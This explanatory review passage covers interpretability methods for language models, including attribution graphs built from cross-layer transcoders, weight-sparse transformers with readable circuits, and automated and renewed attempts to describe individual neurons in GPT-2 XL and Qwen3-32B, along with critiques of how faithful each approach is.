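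They therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add an error term at every layer and token to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP's. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier token) and the scaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

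With these parts fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function. The researchers can now draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of the connection from node s to node t is

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through the fixed attention heads. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose Dallas features add 4 to the input of a Texas feature, the word "state" adds 1 and an error term adds 1. The total is 6, of which two-thirds comes from Dallas and one-sixth from something that nobody can interpret.

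A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They rescale the connections into each node so that their sizes sum to 1, then multiply these shares along every path from a node to the output. The sum over all paths is the node's influence. If "say Austin" features (features that promote the token "Austin") supply 60% of the input to the answer and Texas features supply half of the input to "say Austin", the Texas features have an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through that path. The error term that supplies one-sixth of the Texas input has an influence of 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, typically a tenth of all nodes.

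Even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes, many of them nearly redundant. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to different uses of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group the three by hand into a "supernode". They need supernodes partly because of feature splitting. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them.

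The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of its activations, and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" group also weakened a group that promotes words starting with "DA". These tests are fairly lenient because the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and usually report the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

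### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

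In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote capital cities in general, and these also lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. These results match the graph, which separates finding the state from choosing what kind of answer to give.

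The clearest test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. The swap shows that the model's answer can depend on which state is represented internally, but not how much of the original answer came from that route and how much from the shortcut.

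### The same question in small open models

Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released an open-source version of the method, Circuit Tracer, in 2025. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later Qwen3 4B. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five organisations, reports that people had already made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, which runs the tool online. Ready-made transcoders save users a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 graphics processor takes about 210 hours for a version with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B.

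Gemma 2 2B also seems to take the intermediate step. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph again includes direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Hanna and Mueller used the tool to study how Llama 3.2 1B handles sentences with two possible readings. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested", if the suspect changed the file, or with "was discarded", if the file is the subject of a new clause. The model has features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and changing their activations changes how it continues the fragment. According to the joint review, the behaviours found in small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku.

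### A replication on GPT-2 small

For most prompts, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a graph can't be checked against it. The interpretability company Goodfire therefore chose a task that others had already analysed. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. They found MLP neurons that together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

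For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features in each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the strongest connections to the ten most likely next tokens. They then varied the starting year across about 100 sentences and calculated how much each feature would directly raise or lower every possible two-digit ending.

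The results broadly agreed with the earlier study. Many of the most influential features promote larger numbers, and the method found them without the specialised experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed. In ordinary text, these features tend to fire just before a large number in a series, sometimes in prices and percentages as well as dates.

The details differed more. The top feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote "62" even after 1790. Another feature has an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. Some features don't compare numbers at all. One promotes even numbers when the starting year is odd, another promotes multiples of five, and one of the more influential features promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.

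The differences may be partly because Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence, while Hanna and colleagues combined many. Goodfire suggests that combining sentences might remove some of the irrelevant features. The features may also be narrow because the transcoder was trained to keep few of them active, as the joint review points out. The study calculated direct effects on the logits and did not ablate the features, so it can't show whether GPT-2 small itself relies on such narrow rules. For several features, the calculated effects also didn't match the text that activates them.

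### Grouping and labelling features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so studying thousands of prompts this way is impractical. Three projects have tried to automate the annotation.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and a large one about 60 cents.

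The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time for groups made from the 50 most influential features and 66.6% of the time for the human groups. In a second test, where the task was to recognise texts that activate a group, the scores were almost identical. The tests measure whether a group fits its description, not whether it plays a role in the answer.

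The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt, so it could have inferred Texas from the mention of Dallas. But switching off the groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, so the groups did affect the answer. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method also doesn't account for a feature's layer and token, or for how features are connected.

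In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) instead grouped features by fixed rules. They recorded how each feature responded to four or five related prompts. They labeled a feature "Texas" if it fired on "Texas" in all of them, and "say Austin" if it was in a later layer and fired just before "Austin". Their graph for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight groups.

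To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state and amplified those for another. When they used the Dallas graph as the target, the answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. With human labels for the Dallas graph, it changed for 38, even though those labels covered only 21 features. With random features it never changed. A later version of the paper, from June 2026, extends the test to all pairs of states and to three other kinds of question:

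| Question | Pairs tested | Answer changed with labelled groups (%) | With random features (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so the percentages give the share of pairs for which at least one intervention succeeded. They ran a similar search with random features, which makes the difference between the columns convincing. But some combinations act directly on features for the answer, such as those that promote "Austin", so a successful change doesn't always show that the model went through the intermediate step.

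In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than transcoder features. For each neuron, they calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. They then grouped neurons that were similar in both respects. Language models wrote descriptions of the groups and tested how well these predicted the contributions. For eight groups in the capitals task, automatic and human descriptions predicted the prompt's contributions about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic descriptions predicted effects on the answer better, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65.

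### How much of the computation a graph explains

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. Nobody has published a comparable success rate for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

The transcoders themselves account for some of the failures. These are the figures for the largest or best transcoder in each project:

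| Model | Transcoder features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Same next token as the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | – |
| GPT-2 small (Goodfire) | 589,824 | 79 | – | 59% |

The test prompts differed, so the last column doesn't show that Goodfire's transcoder was better than Anthropic's.

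Even a moderate reconstruction error can make much of a graph untraceable, because errors enter at every layer. Researchers measure this with the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one of Anthropic's example graphs, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones. In the worst cases, the errors hide everything of interest. Haiku refused a deliberately misspelled request to write malware, but almost all the nodes for the misspelled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

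Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a different problem, which a better MLP transcoder wouldn't solve. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Induction heads attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model had identified the right option. Such graphs would also leave out the central step in the Mary-and-John task, which also depends on attention.

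Graphs normally leave out inactive features as well, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To explain why the model invents a fact, researchers need to know why the "unable to answer" features stayed inactive. They can find such features by comparing the prompt with a similar one that the model declines to answer, but only if they already suspect that something is missing.

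The transcoder may also reach the right output by a different route from the model's. When the same feature was changed in the corrected replacement and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the sparsity penalty can increase the risk of such a mismatch. In an artificial model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same output. In preliminary evidence from real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin in a graph could therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

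## Small models trained to have few connections (OpenAI, 2025)

The methods described so far take a trained model and try to separate what training has mixed together. The alternative is to train a small model whose parts are easier to read from the start. Anthropic's researchers tried this first, but gave up on it and turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Why sparse activations weren't enough

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only a few neurons, in some cases just one, could be active at once. Superposition requires combinations of neurons, so it cannot occur when only one is active. The neurons were still hard to interpret, and individual ones could still be polysemantic. For example, with one on-off neuron and four equally likely cases, A to D, the loss is lower if the neuron fires for both A and B (0.69) than if it fires for A alone (0.82), so training favours a neuron with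 two meanings.

The result depends on the type of loss. With squared error, both arrangements score exactly 0.5. Sparse autoencoders learn by minimising squared error, so their training doesn't favour neurons with two meanings in the same way. The result also depends on a shortage of neurons. Three neurons, one each for A, B and C, would bring the loss to zero with only one meaning per neuron. But a language model has far more than four cases to tell apart, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activations would not produce fully monosemantic language models.

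OpenAI made the weights sparse instead, so each neuron is connected to only a few other parts of the network, whatever the text. This differs from sparse activations, where most neurons are silent on any given token. The one-neuron calculation doesn't cover sparse weights because it doesn't include connections. Sparse weights still don't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one thing, since a neuron with few connections can fire for both A and B.

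### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but more mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

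Most of the models had a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, which the researchers call channels. Every neuron in an ordinary model of that width reads from all 2,048 channels, but a neuron in the sparse models can read from only a few. Spreading one concept across many channels would therefore use up scarce connections.

To find out whether this made the models easier to read, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit here consists of nodes, such as a neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

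task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers then pruned an ordinary model that predicted Python code about as well as the sparse one. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the ordinary model's. Part of this gap arises because circuit size is measured by counting edges. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in an ordinary model, where nearly every weight is nonzero, but may have only about a dozen in a sparse one.

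### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotation marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues explain all of them. It works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening token, a bracket joined to a quotation mark, records which mark it is.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process this information. One writes to channel 985, the "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other writes to channel 460, the "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
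3. At the end of the string, head 82 in attention layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

If the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 8 and the other 20 tokens a score of 0, then after the softmax the head puts e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of its attention on the opening mark. It therefore copies almost the full value of the classifier, despite the 20 other tokens.

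If this account is right, the head could not find the quotation mark without the detector, and would have nothing useful to copy without the classifier. The published tests cover the whole circuit, not each of these parts separately. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still closes strings correctly when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails when the circuit's few connections are deleted. Removing features from the Pythia models had also disrupted the behaviour being studied, but circuits built from those features reproduced only part of it.

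Head 82's query, the part that determines what it looks for, seemed to be the same for every token. To check this simplification, the researchers fixed the query at one value across all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The description covers only what these parts do in this task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. However, one node that head 82 writes to keeps the same meaning across the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, and other nodes are less consistent.

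### A circuit that predicts the model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether that average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

Averaging over tokens is an unreliable way to count open brackets, since two among 10 tokens give 0.2 but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did. They also got it to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability closed long lists with too few brackets too. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

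This circuit took more manual work, though. The researchers removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, has only a partial explanation.

### What readability costs

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, because there are more possible connections to choose from. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

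Circuit size is only one measure of readability. A node is easiest to explain when all that matters is whether it is on or off. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, the circuits generally performed worse in models with fewer nonzero weights, even though those models tended to have smaller circuits. In complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

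The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it can't close it, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" of having clean circuits.

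Deleting weights from a finished model would take less computation, but it may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on an image model. After 70% of the weights were removed, the circuits for recognising an object took up about 21% of the network's nodes, up from 20%.

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. Training rewarded accurate translation, as well as correct predictions when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

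The researchers tested the bridges on two four-layer models, one sparse and one ordinary. In the sparse model, they found a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and calculated the change needed to switch it from double to single. They used a bridge to translate that change and added it to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

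These are steering experiments, so they don't show that the ordinary model uses the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary. One use they propose is training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less computing power than explaining everything a large model does.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

Pruning searches through a huge number of combinations of nodes for one that gives the right answers, so it could assemble a circuit that works but that the complete model never uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result largely held up. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, even though Drori counted nodes rather than edges. On the third task,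 only two did.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The right answer after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and after the same phrase with a female name it was "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version of the task, where the answers were "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. No story would have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour.

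Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, which means it mostly relied on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched, so they used the wrong rule even though their task loss was low.

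Pruning could also change what individual nodes responded to. One responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in the pruned one.

Part of the problem is the rescaling just before the unembedding. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the model scales up what is left, and a few nodes that used to contribute little can determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors made the pronoun circuits more faithful in one model but less faithful in another.

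The criticism applies only partly to the quotation-mark circuit. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, and suggests that setting them to their averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues used averages, tested their descriptions of the nodes by activation patching and confirmed that the model fails without its circuits. They also acknowledge that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. The sixteenfold difference in size is the claim most in doubt, because nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a pruning method that rules out such shortcuts.

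### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on ten new samples of text.

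| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6 |
| Drori's ordinary model | Simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | The Pile | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, though the share that have one rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects. The rules can also make a neuron's label more specific. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers, and some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit ones. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

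### Sparse activations again

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, returned to the approach that Anthropic abandoned. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and lets only the eight most active fire on any token. A language model described 100 of these neurons and used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

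The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach that loss, so the readable version took eight times as many. This fits the one-neuron calculation, in which having too few neurons pushes a model to combine meanings. Bricken and colleagues doubted that such models could be fully monosemantic, and this result doesn't refute them. The test also favoured strong activations, which can make a neuron seem to have fewer meanings than it does, and children's stories contain fewer distinctions than general text.

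Because the model's neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check other methods against them. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the directions each learned with those the neurons write. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, although both could have matched the neurons' directions perfectly.

The researchers also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer combined roughly 150 of the original ones, and one mixed signals for body parts, expressions of time and the verbs that follow "they". Because the experiment forced this compression, it shows how readable features can turn into polysemantic neurons, but not that neurons in ordinary models got their mixed meanings this way.

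## Reading single neurons: GPT-2 XL in 2023 and again in 2026

Training a model with sparse weights or sparse activations makes its neurons easier to read, but it takes extra computing power and doesn't help with models that are already trained. The neurons of ordinary models might also be more readable than early attempts suggested. Nick Cammarata has studied this twice in GPT-2 XL, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Goodfire in 2026. GPT-2 XL is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. The 2023 study classed about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable. The 2026 study reportedly found one main meaning for each of about 70% of the neurons it sampled.

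### Describing every neuron with GPT-4

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to label all of GPT-2 XL's neurons without human readers. Cunningham and colleagues later adapted the procedure for features in the Pythia models. In the original, GPT-4 was both the explainer that wrote the descriptions and the simulator that tested them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, explain the procedure:

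1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show the explainer the 20 texts with the highest activations and ask for a short description.
3. Give the simulator only the description and some test passages, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the results: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

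Scores between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret. A neuron can get a fairly high score even if its description misses half of its firings. Suppose it fires equally strongly on two unrelated things, each making up 1% of tokens, and the description mentions only the first. A perfect simulator would then predict half of the firings and raise no false alarms, and the correlation would be √(0.98/1.98), or about 0.70. A neuron that fires on only one thing can still get a low score if the description is vague or leaves out why the neuron fires more strongly on some examples than on others.

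Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Both are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the predictions change by 0.002 with the simulated activations and by 0.010 with the average, the score is 0.8. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

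The choice of test passages also affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any passages that activate a given neuron. The researchers therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score, which mixes passages that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. These scores were higher. EleutherAI points out in a blog post that simulation scoring favours recall and that random passages are a weak test of precision. For example, if a neuron fires only on film titles, the description "films" is too broad. But few random passages mention films, so the error would seldom lower the score.

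### Few good scores, and doubts about those

The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these are not very interesting. The better-known figure is 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons, which Cammarata later called the project's most generous measure. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a top-and-random score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons, so the 1.7% probably corresponds to a cutoff of around 0.7. At that level, the predictions account for about half of the variance in a neuron's activation (0.7² = 0.49).

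Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. They were low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions improved the scores. The 1.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of neurons that can be described well.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted it to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. This was consistent with the superposition hypothesis, but the comparison favoured the directions because the procedure adjusted only them to raise the score.

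In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 itself had rated highest. These covered the top 0.6% of neurons, roughly 1,800 of them. They first treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neuron didn't fire in more than a third of the cases where its description implied it would. They then treated each description as a claim that the model uses the neuron to process that concept. When they intervened on the neurons, they found "little to no causal efficacy".

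That result is less surprising given that GPT-4 received only the text that activates a neuron, so its descriptions leave out what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The same description would fit whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences.

### One main job with offshoots

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay arguing that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from such results. He accepts that many neurons respond to things that look unrelated, but disputes that the combinations are arbitrary. On the superposition account, a network that runs out of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Cammarata thinks a neuron usually begins with one pattern and adds related ones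 during training, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. He calls this recursive generalization.

One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the texts that most strongly activated the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired on "pr", on base64 strings and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but according to the passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), the base64 strings encoded words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

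His most prominent example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model. Researchers had long cited the neuron as polysemantic because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also fires on pool tables, but not on the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. A theme is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron responds to new images, including ones that should leave it inactive.

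A neuron can have a single theme and still respond to several things that a user of a feature map would want to tell apart. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars. Later parts of the network would need other neurons to determine which is in the picture.

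For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which is more than three times the size limit for a small model. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The term "pole" reflects how neurons work in many recent models, where each activation is the product of two numbers:

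activation = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u depend on the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because u can be positive or negative, so can the activation, and the neuron can respond strongly to a different kind of text in each direction, called a pole. The share with one main job is higher for poles than for whole neurons, because a neuron counts only if both of its poles do. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

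The new figure for GPT-2 XL comes from a random sample of 500 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of them have just one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance in selecting the neurons can't explain much of the difference from 1.7%.

### Why 1.7% and 70% answer different questions

The 2023 figure is the share of neurons that GPT-4 described well enough to predict their activations from the description. The 2026 figure is the share that seem to have one main meaning when a researcher studies them with better tools. A neuron that fires on several kinds of bargain hunting could easily pass the 2026 test, but it would fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 had described it as "shopping", or if its activation varied a lot from one bargain to another. The neuron with two equal and unrelated meanings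 could score 0.70 on the 2023 test but shouldn't pass the 2026 test.

The two attempts also used different describers and treated weak activations differently. Weak activations count towards a correlation but can be ignored when judging a neuron's main function. As thezvi notes, the jump from 1.7% to 90% that some readers took from the essay is not a like-for-like comparison, because it also switches from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B. Scoring the 2026 descriptions with the 2023 procedure would show how much of the change comes from better descriptions and how much from more lenient scoring.

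According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. One neuron in the essay tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. It is hard to say whether that is one concept or several joined in a long sentence, and under a loose enough standard, almost any neuron could count as having a single meaning.

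Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He says the share depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected to him. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely aren't arbitrary mixtures. That is a weaker claim than saying they each have one main job, because a neuron with three related jobs would also qualify. He considers the exact number less important than why things share a neuron.

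Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. A neuron could play a harmless part in most contexts but a different one in combination with another neuron. This is a problem for any feature map, but especially for a method that ignores weak activations, because many of them can add up to a large effect on the output.

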